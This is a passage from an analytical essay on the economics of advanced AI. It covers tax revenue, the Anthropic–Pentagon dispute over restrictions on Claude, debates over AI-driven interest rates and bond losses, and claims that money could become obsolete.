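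Slow growth would be a bigger problem. If labour's share fell to 10% while output stayed at 100, revenue would drop from 24 to 16.5, and output would have to grow by about 45% to restore the lost revenue. AI that replaced workers without adding much to output would leave governments short of money just as more people needed help, and many governments already have large debts.

Real governments also rely heavily on taxing work. In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions each raise roughly a quarter of tax revenue. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and other investment income, so taxes on work raise somewhat less than half of the total. In 2024 these taxes took an average of 34.9% of the cost of employing a single worker on average pay. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according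 to Drago and Laine. The US federal government depends on work more than most, since it gets over four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes.

### What governments could tax instead

Profits are the obvious replacement, but companies can easily move them abroad. A company can assign its patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other branches pay that subsidiary to use them. AI companies could do the same with a model's weights, since these are a file and few employees would have to move with them. If half of the capital income in the example moved abroad, the government would collect 19.5, less than before AI arrived. A tax that compensated workers in full would have to take 51% of what was left.

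Norway can take 78% of oil companies' profits because the companies can't move the oil fields. The closest equivalents for AI are land, electricity and data centres. A company can choose where to build its next data centre, but it can't easily move one that is already connected to the grid. High taxes would therefore raise money from existing data centres at the risk of driving away new ones.

Taxes on consumption are harder to avoid because they depend on where customers live, and they also give some revenue to countries with no AI companies. They already raise roughly 30% of tax revenue in the OECD. But people without wages would have little to spend unless the government gave them an income, so consumption taxes alone could not replace taxes on work.

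Governments could also own part of the AI industry and collect dividends, as Norway does with shares in foreign companies. That would protect them from a shift of income from labour to capital, as long as those shares kept their value after AGI.

Countries could limit tax avoidance by acting together, but their 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax shows how hard this is. In January 2026 the participating countries exempted American multinationals from its main cross-border rules. Most leading AI companies are American, though other countries can still apply a minimum tax to the profits these companies report there.

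*The Sovereign Individual* predicted that talented people would escape taxation by moving. AI makes it more likely that profits will move to escape taxation, while the people who have lost their wages stay where they are.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Drago and Laine expect AI companies to gain economic power that only states have had. The first serious contest between such a company and a government began in late 2025. Anthropic had been supplying its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies under contracts that forbade using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

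Both uses matter to the arguments about citizens' power because autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who can refuse orders, and AI could watch far more people than human agents can. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance. The Pentagon objected to a private company limiting what the armed forces could lawfully do. One of its officials said Anthropic had suggested the military call the company in real time to request an exception.

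According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force it to supply Claude without them. The threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential.

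Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help with the changeover. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Agencies began cutting off access to Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department and others followed within a week.

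Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The California court temporarily blocked the first designation and the federal ban in late March, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Judge Rita Lin wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

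On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports the government's argument that the two designations were separate actions under separate laws. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation during a war to spare one company a "relatively contained" financial loss.

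Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in November.

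### What each side could do to the other

The government could act within hours, but Anthropic waited about a month for a temporary court order and six months for a full ruling. The second designation still stands. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the government didn't get the unrestricted Claude it wanted, and it didn't cripple Anthropic, whose research had sped up by October.

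Anthropic had less control over Claude than the Pentagon had suggested. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once it was in use. Its two restrictions were only promises in a contract. The government eventually conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The concession helped Anthropic in court, but it also means the military can't rule out hidden loyalties in any company's model.

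The company's main leverage was its next model. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei about their draft contract that "we are very close here". After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the White House discussed working together on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A government has a strong reason to stay on good terms with a supplier if it thinks the supplier's next product may be much better than anyone else's.

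That leverage depends on how far ahead the company is. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If only one company had AGI, the government would have no other supplier and would have to accept the company's terms or take control by force of law, as the US government does in Zweibelson's scenario.

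Anthropic's best defence was the courts, which are also part of the state. It relied on judges to enforce the constitution and on officials to obey them. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the company argued that a government that dislikes a product can simply not buy it. In a country without independent courts, Anthropic would have had little protection.

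### Why states would probably stay on top

An AI company needs land, electricity, chips and bank accounts, and a government can cut off all of them. Its data centres are too large to hide, and it depends on courts and police to enforce its ownership of them. The government can also imprison its executives. In November 2020, Ant Group, a Chinese financial company with hundreds of millions of customers, had no way to resist when regulators stopped it from selling about $37 billion of shares two days before trading was due to start.

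Even a company with an army may eventually lose power to a state. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. It ruled much of India, but under a charter that Parliament could change, and in 1858 the British government took over its territory and troops. By then the company had ruled parts of India for about a century, so a state may be slow to take control when a company's power is far away and its profits are welcome at home.

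AGI could weaken this advantage by making governments depend on the companies they are supposed to control. Soldiers and police protect a government only if they obey it. If one company's AI ran the weapons, the tax office and the communications network, the government might be unable to act against that company without its help. Using several suppliers, keeping people in command and testing models independently would reduce this risk and also make it harder for the government's own leaders to stage a coup.

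The US and China have the most power over AI companies because they have the companies, the chips and the armed forces. Most other countries could lose revenue from taxes on domestic work while the profits went abroad, and they have less to bargain with. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies' digital revenue the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The companies had lobbied against the tax for years without success.

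## Would interest rates soar and government bonds collapse?

A government that collects less tax can borrow more, as long as investors will lend to it at a rate it can afford. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that people who already hold government bonds with decades left to run will soon lose nearly everything, in a 167-page letter to investors in his hedge fund dated 24 November 2026. A stock analyst later posted the whole letter online, Dina reports.

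### From faster research to worthless gold

Aschenbrenner expects 2027 to bring two to six years' worth of AI progress at the 2024 pace, with a middle estimate of three, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026). Another, 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), gives a timeline in which Claude fully automates half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, and full superintelligence arrives in 2028.

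In August 2026, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude did none of this work fully autonomously. To meet Aschenbrenner's dates, it would have to be doing half of the work within ten months and nearly all of it five months later. Aschenbrenner concedes that the curve behind these dates is a hypothesis he did not fit to data. He also accepts that researchers who write 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce.

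Later in the letter, in a passage that Landymore quotes, Aschenbrenner writes, "With your long-duration bond portfolio wiped out, you park your wealth in gold." But in his scenario, mining companies reach the asteroids in the early 2030s, gold becomes plentiful and its price collapses too.

Property would do no better. City buildings are expensive because they are close to workers and infrastructure and cost a lot to build. 金融界's *黄金房产不再避险？* (2026) reports Aschenbrenner's view that robots would weaken both reasons, since industry could move to deserts or out to sea and construction would become cheap. He expects superintelligence to create about $500 trillion of new wealth and destroy about $500 trillion of existing wealth. He gives the *Mona Lisa* as an example of a safe investment, but admits that France isn't selling it.

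These losses would come at different times. Bond prices could fall as soon as enough investors changed their minds, but asteroid mining and robot-built cities would come after superintelligence. The bond prediction is older than the letter, since Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that AGI would push real interest rates above 10%.

### Why people might stop saving

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) makes the best-known argument for high rates. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die, have little reason to save, so lenders would want more interest.

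Someone who spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $130,000 next year will value an extra dollar less next year, because she will be richer. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her spending, a dollar next year is worth about 77 cents to her today. If she also discounts the future by 1% out of impatience, she will lend a dollar only if she gets back at least about $1.31 a year later.

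If everyone thought like this, everyone would want to borrow against next year's income and spend the money now. But they can't all do so, because the goods they would buy don't exist yet. The interest rate has to rise until people are content to spend only what the economy produces today. Economists summarise this as

r = d + c × g

where r is the real interest rate, d is impatience, g is the expected annual growth of consumption, and c measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With d at 1% and c at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If c is 2, the rates are 5% and 61%.

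Aschenbrenner's 10% wouldn't require explosive growth. Growth of 9% would be enough if c is 1, and 4.5% if c is 2.

The risk of extinction affects interest rates in the same way as greater impatience, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. A 5% chance of extinction each year would add about five percentage points to interest rates. The working paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow et al., 2023) therefore treats interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI, whether the outcome is good or bad.

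Borrowers could push rates up as well. In an earlier example, a system that did a worker's job cost $100,000 and earned $40,000 a year. A company that could buy such systems would gain by borrowing at any rate below 40%, and would outbid a government that hoped to pay 3%. Some of this borrowing has begun. In September 2026 the head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, said that the largest technology companies were investing more than their operations brought in and increasingly relying on debt, according to 虎嗅网's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026). If chips stay scarce, though, part of the borrowed money will only raise their price, which would lower the return on each dollar and limit the interest a company could afford.

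The historical evidence is mixed. Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates have tended to be higher in countries that went on to grow faster. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, cite several earlier studies, many of them of shorter-term rates, that found a weak or even negative link. No country has ever grown at 30% a year for long, so applying the formula to explosive growth extrapolates far beyond the data.

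### How much a bond would lose

A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment when it matures. If it pays $100 in 30 years and investors want a real return of 2% a year, they will pay about $55 for it. If they want 10%, they will pay less than $6, so anyone who has to sell loses about 90%. Bonds that mature sooner lose much less:

| Bond with a promised real payment of $100 | Price at 2% | Price at 10% | Loss |
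|---|---|---|---|
| Due in 1 year | $98 | $91 | 7% |
| Due in 10 years | $82 | $39 | 53% |
| Due in 30 years | $55 | $6 | 90% |
| Due in 30 years, also paying $2 a year | $100 | $25 | 75% |

Much smaller changes in rates have already caused losses of this kind. Austria sold bonds due in 2120 that paid 0.85% a year. When interest rates rose by a few percentage points after 2020, the bonds lost more than two-thirds of their market price, though Austria never missed a payment.

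An investor who held an inflation-protected bond until it matured would still receive everything the government had promised, but would miss out on the higher return available elsewhere. Someone with one-year bonds would do well, because she could soon lend the money again at 10%. "Wiped out" therefore fairly describes owners of very long bonds who need to sell them, but is an exaggeration for many others.

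Forced bond sales are the main danger to the financial system. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors asked for their money. Pension funds are in a better position because higher rates also reduce the amount they need today to pay a pension in 30 years. But British pension funds that had borrowed against their bonds nearly ran out of cash in September 2022, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to stop the fall in prices.

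Higher rates would lower property prices as they do bond prices, but rents can rise, while a bond's payments are fixed. An investor who wants a 5% return and expects rent to grow by 1% a year will pay 25 times the annual rent. If she wants 13%, she will pay only about eight times the rent, but if she also expects rent to grow by 9% a year, she will again pay 25 times. Aschenbrenner's forecast for property therefore depends on rents failing to keep up with incomes. That is plausible for warehouses and offices, which robots could build anywhere, but less so for a house by a popular beach, because robots can't easily make more coast and richer buyers would compete for it.

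### Could governments still pay?

A bondholder's loss isn't a loss for the government. The government goes on paying the low rate it agreed to, and pays the new rate only on new debt and on old debt that it has to replace. What matters for its solvency is how fast the debt grows compared with the economy:

new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + deficit before interest

Here g is growth in output, and both ratios and the deficit are shares of output. Suppose that debt equals 100% of output and that all of it already pays the new rate:

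| Real rate | Growth | Deficit before interest | Debt after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | none | 92% |
| 10% | 3% | none | 107% |
| 31% | 30% | none | 101% |
| 10% | 20% | 7.5% of output | 99% |

With d at 1% and c at 1, the formula for interest rates gives a rate of 21% when the economy grows by 20% a year, so debt slightly outgrows the economy, as in the third row. With c at 2 and growth of 30%, debt would reach 124% of output in a single year. A government could easily afford 10% interest if the economy grew by 20% a year, but for rates to be that low, something would have to hold them well below what the formula predicts.

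The last row combines the boom with the earlier tax example, in which revenue fell from 24% of output to 16.5% as income moved from workers to owners of capital. If public spending stayed at the same share of output, the resulting deficit would cancel nearly all the benefit from growth.

Governments would be in the most danger if investors expected a boom before it began. After three years with a 10% interest rate and 3% growth, debt would reach about 122% of output. If growth then jumped to 20%, debt would fall to 94% after three more years. If the boom never came, debt would reach 193% after ten years. Because investors move money across borders, a country with no AI industry might have to pay interest rates as high as America's while its own economy grew more slowly.

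Governments would have some time to react to higher interest rates. The US replaces about a third of its debt each year. If the new debt paid 10% while the rest still paid 2%, and the economy grew 3%, US debt would rise from 100% to only about 102% of output in the first year. Countries that borrow for shorter periods would face higher interest costs sooner.

A government that borrows in its own currency could also have its central bank hold rates down by promising to buy bonds at a fixed price with newly created money. The Federal Reserve kept long-term rates at or below 2.5% from 1942 to 1951, and the Bank of Japan held its ten-year rate near zero for years after 2016. Caps like these keep bond prices from falling, but inflation can still reduce what the payments will buy. American inflation approached 20% in early 1947, while holders of government bonds earned about 2.5%.

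A cap would be harder to maintain if investors could earn 40% from AI. Nearly all bondholders would want to sell, and the central bank would have to create enough money to buy their bonds. If inflation rose to 12% while bonds paid 3%, investors would lose about 8% of their buying power each year, though inflation-protected bonds would avoid most of this loss. Aschenbrenner's prediction could then come true even if quoted bond prices didn't fall.

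### What bond prices show

When Chow and his co-authors published their argument in January 2023, the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of about 1.5%. By late 2025 the rate was about 2.5%, much of which probably reflects the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation and heavy government borrowing. With d at 1% and c at 1, a rate of 2.5% fits expected growth of only 1.5% a year. In the interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still explaining why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

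Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of such AI within ten years. This is too strong if it means that investors gave the idea no weight at all. Suppose investors think there is some chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in five years' time and stay there. With the same values of d and c, yields today would be:

| Chance of the boom | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
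|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Certain | 16.2% | 25.9% |

A 30-year bond would be nearly worthless in a boom, so a 10% chance of a boom takes about 10% off the bond's price. Spread over 30 years, that discount adds only 0.4 percentage points to the yield, and ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can easily move yields by more. Yields of 2.5% are therefore good evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth to start soon, but weak evidence about whether they give it a 10% chance.

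Changes in yields offer another test, because yields should rise if investors learn from a new AI model that a boom is more likely. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields on US government bonds moved from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

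Bond yields fell around the model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The drop began up to three weeks before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had seen the models in advance, and lasted for about six weeks afterwards. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so a change in expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of different bonds tested, they found a probability of about 4% that chance alone would produce a change this extreme within 15 trading days on either side of a release. For the window of 30 days, the probability was 13%, which most economists would not count as a clear result.

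They then separated good news about AI progress from bad. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median predicted date for general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group, where the probability for the shorter window was below 1%, and didn't rise around the second.

This evidence is suggestive but not very solid. More than half of the releases were in 2025, so many of the windows overlap and the releases' effects are hard to separate. Leaving out two or three dates can make the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. The share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to most AI companies, moved around the releases much as it did around random dates. That is surprising if investors were learning something important about AI.

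The size of the fall is also hard to explain with the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points for all 30. Alternatively, each could have reduced the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an abundance that makes money useless, by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for better AI to make investors so much gloomier about growth, or so much more confident that nothing extreme will happen. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take AI's effects on the whole economy seriously, but leave open what effects investors expect.

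Central bankers care about this because AI could raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If it does, a central bank that keeps its own rate unchanged will cause inflation. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, warned in May 2026 that AI could bring stagflation, which is high inflation with weak growth. Andrews and Farboodi cite his warning among arguments that good news about AI raises rates by making companies want to invest more.

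The investment firm PIMCO disagrees. It thinks that AI may increase demand for safe assets and lower the neutral rate in the next few years. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, it uses a model by Federal Reserve staff to estimate that about half of the fall in yields around AI releases came from a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for long-term lending. PIMCO manages bonds and has an interest in this conclusion, but yields did fall around the releases.

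The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point on 16 September 2026, the first increase in three years, according to 虎嗅网. The increase is not evidence for Aschenbrenner's prediction, which concerns rates many times higher over much longer periods.

### Why AI might lower rates

In 2023, Chow and his co-authors wrote that explosive growth would cause high real interest rates under every mainstream economic model. The 2026 version of their paper lists some models in which it wouldn't, as Andrews and Farboodi point out, and other economists have since built more.

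One reason is that the g in the formula is the growth lenders expect in their own consumption, which may differ from the economy's growth. Suppose the economy grows by 11% a year, but most of the gains go to people who own AI companies. A worker who fears that her income will shrink by 2% a year would, with the same d and c, accept a real return of minus 1%. If people like her hold most of the bonds, rates could fall during a boom.

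Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has modelled this idea. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return on shares over safe loans grows from 6% to more than 20%.

The weak point is that such a large gap gives the owners of AI a strong reason to borrow from worried workers and buy more shares, which would push the interest rate back up. The gap can last only if something stops them, such as fear of a crash or lenders who refuse. Aschenbrenner's own fund borrowed heavily to buy AI shares and had to sell most of its public holdings in July 2026, so these limits are real, but it is unclear whether they could hold back a whole class of investors for years.

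A study by Daniel Björkegren, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This fits the idea of unequal gains, because companies can charge more for closed models, whereas free models spread the benefits more widely. But there were few releases, and the companies that publish their models differ from the others in many ways.

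Rich people also save more of their income than poor people. The economist Ricardo Caballero argues that a boom in AI shares would therefore add to total saving and lower interest rates, which would support high share prices. Rates could fall this way even if nearly everyone expected to get richer.

Uncertainty lowers rates too, because people save more when they don't know what will happen to them. Fear of unemployment, unlike fear of extinction, gives them a reason to save. If c is 1, the formula becomes roughly r = d + g − s², where s, the standard deviation of annual growth, measures uncertainty. With expected growth of 10% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the rate is 1% + 10% − 9%, or 2%. But when Andrews and Farboodi tested this explanation in a simplified model, changes in uncertainty accounted for very little of the fall in yields.

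The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that good news about AI makes the US government look more likely to pay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should also have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that it had.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection, that growth brings new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. A fifth television is worth little to anyone, but a sick person who expects a cure in ten years has good reason to save for it now. If AI produced many things that people badly wanted and couldn't yet buy, extra money would keep its value to them and c would be small. With c at 0.2, growth of 30% would give an interest rate of only 7%.

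Interest rates can stay low during fast growth, as they did in China in the 2000s. The economy grew by about 10% a year, while savers earned close to nothing on bank deposits after inflation. Households still saved well over a quarter of their income, partly because they had to pay for medical care, education and old age themselves. The government also limited the interest that banks could pay and made it hard to invest abroad. Unequal gains, worry about future expenses and caps on deposit rates can evidently hold rates down for a decade, at least when growth is 10% and the state controls the banks.

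Other assumptions lead to high rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an earlier paper by Maresca, assumes that a household's share of AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. People then compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates can rise well before any boom. Maresca's models produce high or low rates depending on what people expect to get from AI and how they can invest.

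### Have investors simply not noticed?

Chow and colleagues read low interest rates as a sign that either transformative AI is a long way off or investors are badly wrong about it. They leaned towards the first explanation, because bond markets are large and anyone who spots a mistake in them can make money from it. Aschenbrenner thinks investors are wrong. According to 凤凰网, he calculates that share prices reflect only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's AI progress in 2027, while he expects three years' worth.

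If investors are wrong about bonds, the mistake may take a long time to correct. Someone who expects bond prices to fall can borrow a 30-year bond, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less. Meanwhile, she has to pay the interest on the bond, and she may run out of money if prices rise first. The bet would also pay off mainly in worlds where she was already much richer or about to die, so the profit would be worth little to her. Investors who privately agreed with Aschenbrenner might therefore not bet against bonds.

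Bonds are useful even to people who think he is probably right. His letter estimates a 10% or so chance that an AI accident leads governments to halt development, in which case he thinks share prices could fall by 80%. Investors would then probably rush to buy government bonds, as they did in 2008. A fund full of AI shares might accept a poor return on bonds to insure against such a crash.

The three main bets of Aschenbrenner's fund are on Anthropic, memory chips and computing power rather than on rising interest rates. The fund has also stopped short selling for now. All three bets could pay off if AI companies grew very rich while the interest rate on government bonds stayed at 2.5%.

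## Would money stop mattering?

Aschenbrenner's bets would all pay out in dollars, but Elon Musk predicts that "money won't matter in 2036." Musk, who briefly became the world's first trillionaire after his company SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, made the prediction that July in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk argues that people want money only for what it buys, such as food, housing, transport and entertainment. He expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years, and humanoid robots to let it do physical work as well. Once AI and robots supply more than anyone could consume, he thinks people will no longer need money. Until then they will, and he suggests that the Treasury send them cheques.

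Elon Musk predicted on a podcast that money "disappears as a concept" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). But he hasn't said what would replace monetary exchange (Ramesh, 2026, *"Money won't matter in 2036" Elon Musk predicts*). The Israeli newspaper Globes pointed out that he was launching an app for sending money at the time.

"Money won't matter" could mean that goods become nearly free, that prices fall, that people abandon state currencies, or that wealth stops giving its owners power. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, prices can fall while people still work for wages, and a billionaire's shares could keep their value in a country that had abandoned its currency.

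### Could everything become nearly free?

Some goods have already become far cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that an hour's work in 1992 bought tens of thousands of times as much artificial light as in 1800. People responded by using far more light and spending the rest of their income on other things. Since 1901, food has fallen from more than 40% of American families' budgets to about 13%, while housing has risen from less than a quarter to about a third.

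Even after explosive growth, most people would still have far less than they could consume. World output is about $14,000 per person a year. Ten years of growth at 30% would raise it to nearly $200,000, roughly twice the American average today, and people who live on $200,000 a year still care about money. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in rich countries would rise four- to eightfold in a century and that people would then work about 15 hours a week. He was right about living standards, but most full-time employees still work around 40 hours.

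Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University, gave the fullest academic response to Musk in October 2026, as Gudmundsson (2026) reports in *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?*. Andersson thinks the idea should be taken seriously, because money is largely a way to deal with scarcity, and less scarcity would change what people need it for. But robots that could build millions of homes still couldn't create more land in central Stockholm. Energy, minerals and people's attention would also stay limited. As long as there isn't enough of something for everyone who wants it, someone has to decide who gets it.

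Computing power would be scarce too, however good AI became. A chip running an AI tutor can't search for a new drug at the same time. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* cites the economics writer Noah Smith's argument that limits on energy and computing would force people to save AI for its most valuable uses and leave the rest of the work to humans. More chips would ease the shortage, but people would also find more uses for them.

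Greater output can't solve the shortage of positional goods, which people value partly because others lack them. Suppose a town has 100 seafront houses and 1,000 families who want one. If every family's income doubles, the houses will cost about twice as much and the same 900 families will go without. In *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟*, an essay on the interview, Xi Chunying (2026) similarly argues that Musk's cheques could push up the prices of city land, good schools and other things that robots can't multiply.

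In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests, as a way out, that people might move into virtual worlds and arrange them however they liked. This would satisfy people who want a seafront house for the view, but not anyone who wants to own the only real one.

### Could a computer replace prices?

Scarce goods have to be shared out somehow, but not necessarily with money. Governments have also used ration books, queues and lotteries. Andersson compares Musk with Karl Marx, who also expected markets and money to lose their function. Marx thought common ownership would bring this about, whereas Musk expects capitalism to do it.

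The Chinese economist Zhu Jiaming follows the same comparison much further in *关于人工智能导致货币消亡进程的几个问题*, an essay of July 2026 on how AI could bring about the end of money. He describes three things that money does and a condition behind each:

- **It carries information.** A price sums up what millions of people know about supply and demand, as Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945. People need prices because this knowledge is scattered.
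- **It is a claim on other people's work.** This matters because work is scarce.
- **It is a record.** Strangers can't remember who has contributed what, so they accept money as evidence. Zhu takes this from a 1998 paper by the economist Narayana Kocherlakota called "Money Is Memory".

AI could weaken all three conditions by gathering the scattered information, doing the work and remembering everything.

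Economists have argued for a century about whether a planner could do without markets. Ludwig von Mises claimed in 1920 that without markets there would be no real prices, and so no way to tell whether a plan wasted resources. In 1936 Oskar Lange answered that planners could announce trial prices, then raise them where goods ran short and lower them where goods piled up. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to calculate prices directly, while working out how a plywood trust should use its machines. If one more hour on a machine would yield five more sheets of plywood, that hour is worth five sheets. A computer that knows the goal and the limits on resources can therefore calculate prices without any trade.

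Attempts to do without money have gone badly. Soviet Russia seized grain, paid workers in goods and banned private trade from 1918 to 1921. Industry collapsed, peasants resisted and Lenin brought money back. China tried free canteens and distribution without payment during the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958. Zhu concludes that no government can abolish money by decree while goods are scarce, knowledge is scattered and nothing else can coordinate the economy. He thinks AI might provide another way to coordinate it.

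Kantorovich's method needs a goal, however. A plywood trust can aim to make more plywood, but a country contains millions of people who want different things. If people can ask for things without giving anything up, too many will ask for a seafront house. An AI that watched people might learn who wanted one most, but many would resent the surveillance, and some would learn to fake enthusiasm. The simplest solution is to give everyone a limited budget and let them choose how to spend it.

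That budget would look a lot like money. Marx proposed labour vouchers that people could exchange for goods but couldn't pass on, save up or lend at interest. An AI planner could issue something similar, which would end money in the strict sense. People would still have to budget, and many would trade the goods among themselves. Zhu himself points out that Lange, near the end of his life, considered computers very good for planning but unable to replace markets.

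### What would happen to prices?

Economists express the link between money and prices as

M × V = P × Y

where M is the amount of money, V is its velocity (how many times a year the average dollar buys newly produced goods and services), P is the price level and Y is output. If M and V stay fixed while output grows by 30%, prices fall by about 23%, because 1/1.3 is 0.77. To get 2% inflation instead, the amount of money has to grow by about 33%, because 1.3 × 1.02 is 1.33.

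Musk told The Economist that inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services", which leaves out velocity, the rate at which money is spent. Velocity can change quickly. In the US it fell by about a fifth in the first half of 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home and the government sent them money.

| Output growth | Money growth | Change in velocity | Change in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
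| 30% | none | none | −23% |
| 30% | 33% | none | +2% |
| 30% | 33% | −20% | −18% |
| 10% | 33% | none | +21% |

Falling prices have a bad reputation because of the Great Depression. American prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and people's incomes fell even further, so many couldn't repay their debts. Prices also fell 1 to 2% a year from the mid-1870s to the mid-1890s. Indebted farmers suffered, but output was growing fast and the economy coped.

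A boom caused by AI would be more like the second case. With M and V fixed, total income in dollars stays the same, so a borrower with an average income could still make her payments. But if income moved from workers to the owners of AI, few borrowers would have an average income. A worker whose pay fell by half would still owe $300,000 on her mortgage, and after a 23% fall in prices that sum would buy what $390,000 had bought a year earlier.

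Deflation could also lead people to hoard cash. If prices fell by 23% over a year, a banknote would gain 30% in buying power. Suppose that savers and borrowers would otherwise agree on a real interest rate of 10%. The rate in dollars would have to be about −15%, and nobody would lend at that rate when they could keep the cash. People would hoard money instead of spending or lending it, velocity would drop, and prices would fall even faster. If the real rate were 31%, as the simplest formula predicts for growth of 30%, the rate in dollars would be slightly above zero and this problem would disappear. The harm from deflation would therefore depend on how AI affects interest rates, which is still unsettled.

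### What a central bank could do

A central bank can create unlimited amounts of its own currency, so in principle it can always prevent prices from falling. It usually cuts its interest rate first, and once the rate is near zero, it can buy bonds with new money. This works less reliably, because the sellers may hold on to the money instead of spending it. The Federal Reserve's assets grew from about $0.9 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2008 and 2014, yet inflation was below the Fed's 2% target for most of the next few years.

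Musk's cheques would be more effective, since people who need money tend to spend it. The American money supply, including bank deposits, was about $22 trillion at the end of 2025. A 33% increase would be about $7 trillion, or roughly $21,000 for every American, and would not require higher taxes. This is an upper limit, because banks also create money when they lend. Even so, Musk is right that a government could hand out a lot of new money without causing inflation if output grew that fast.

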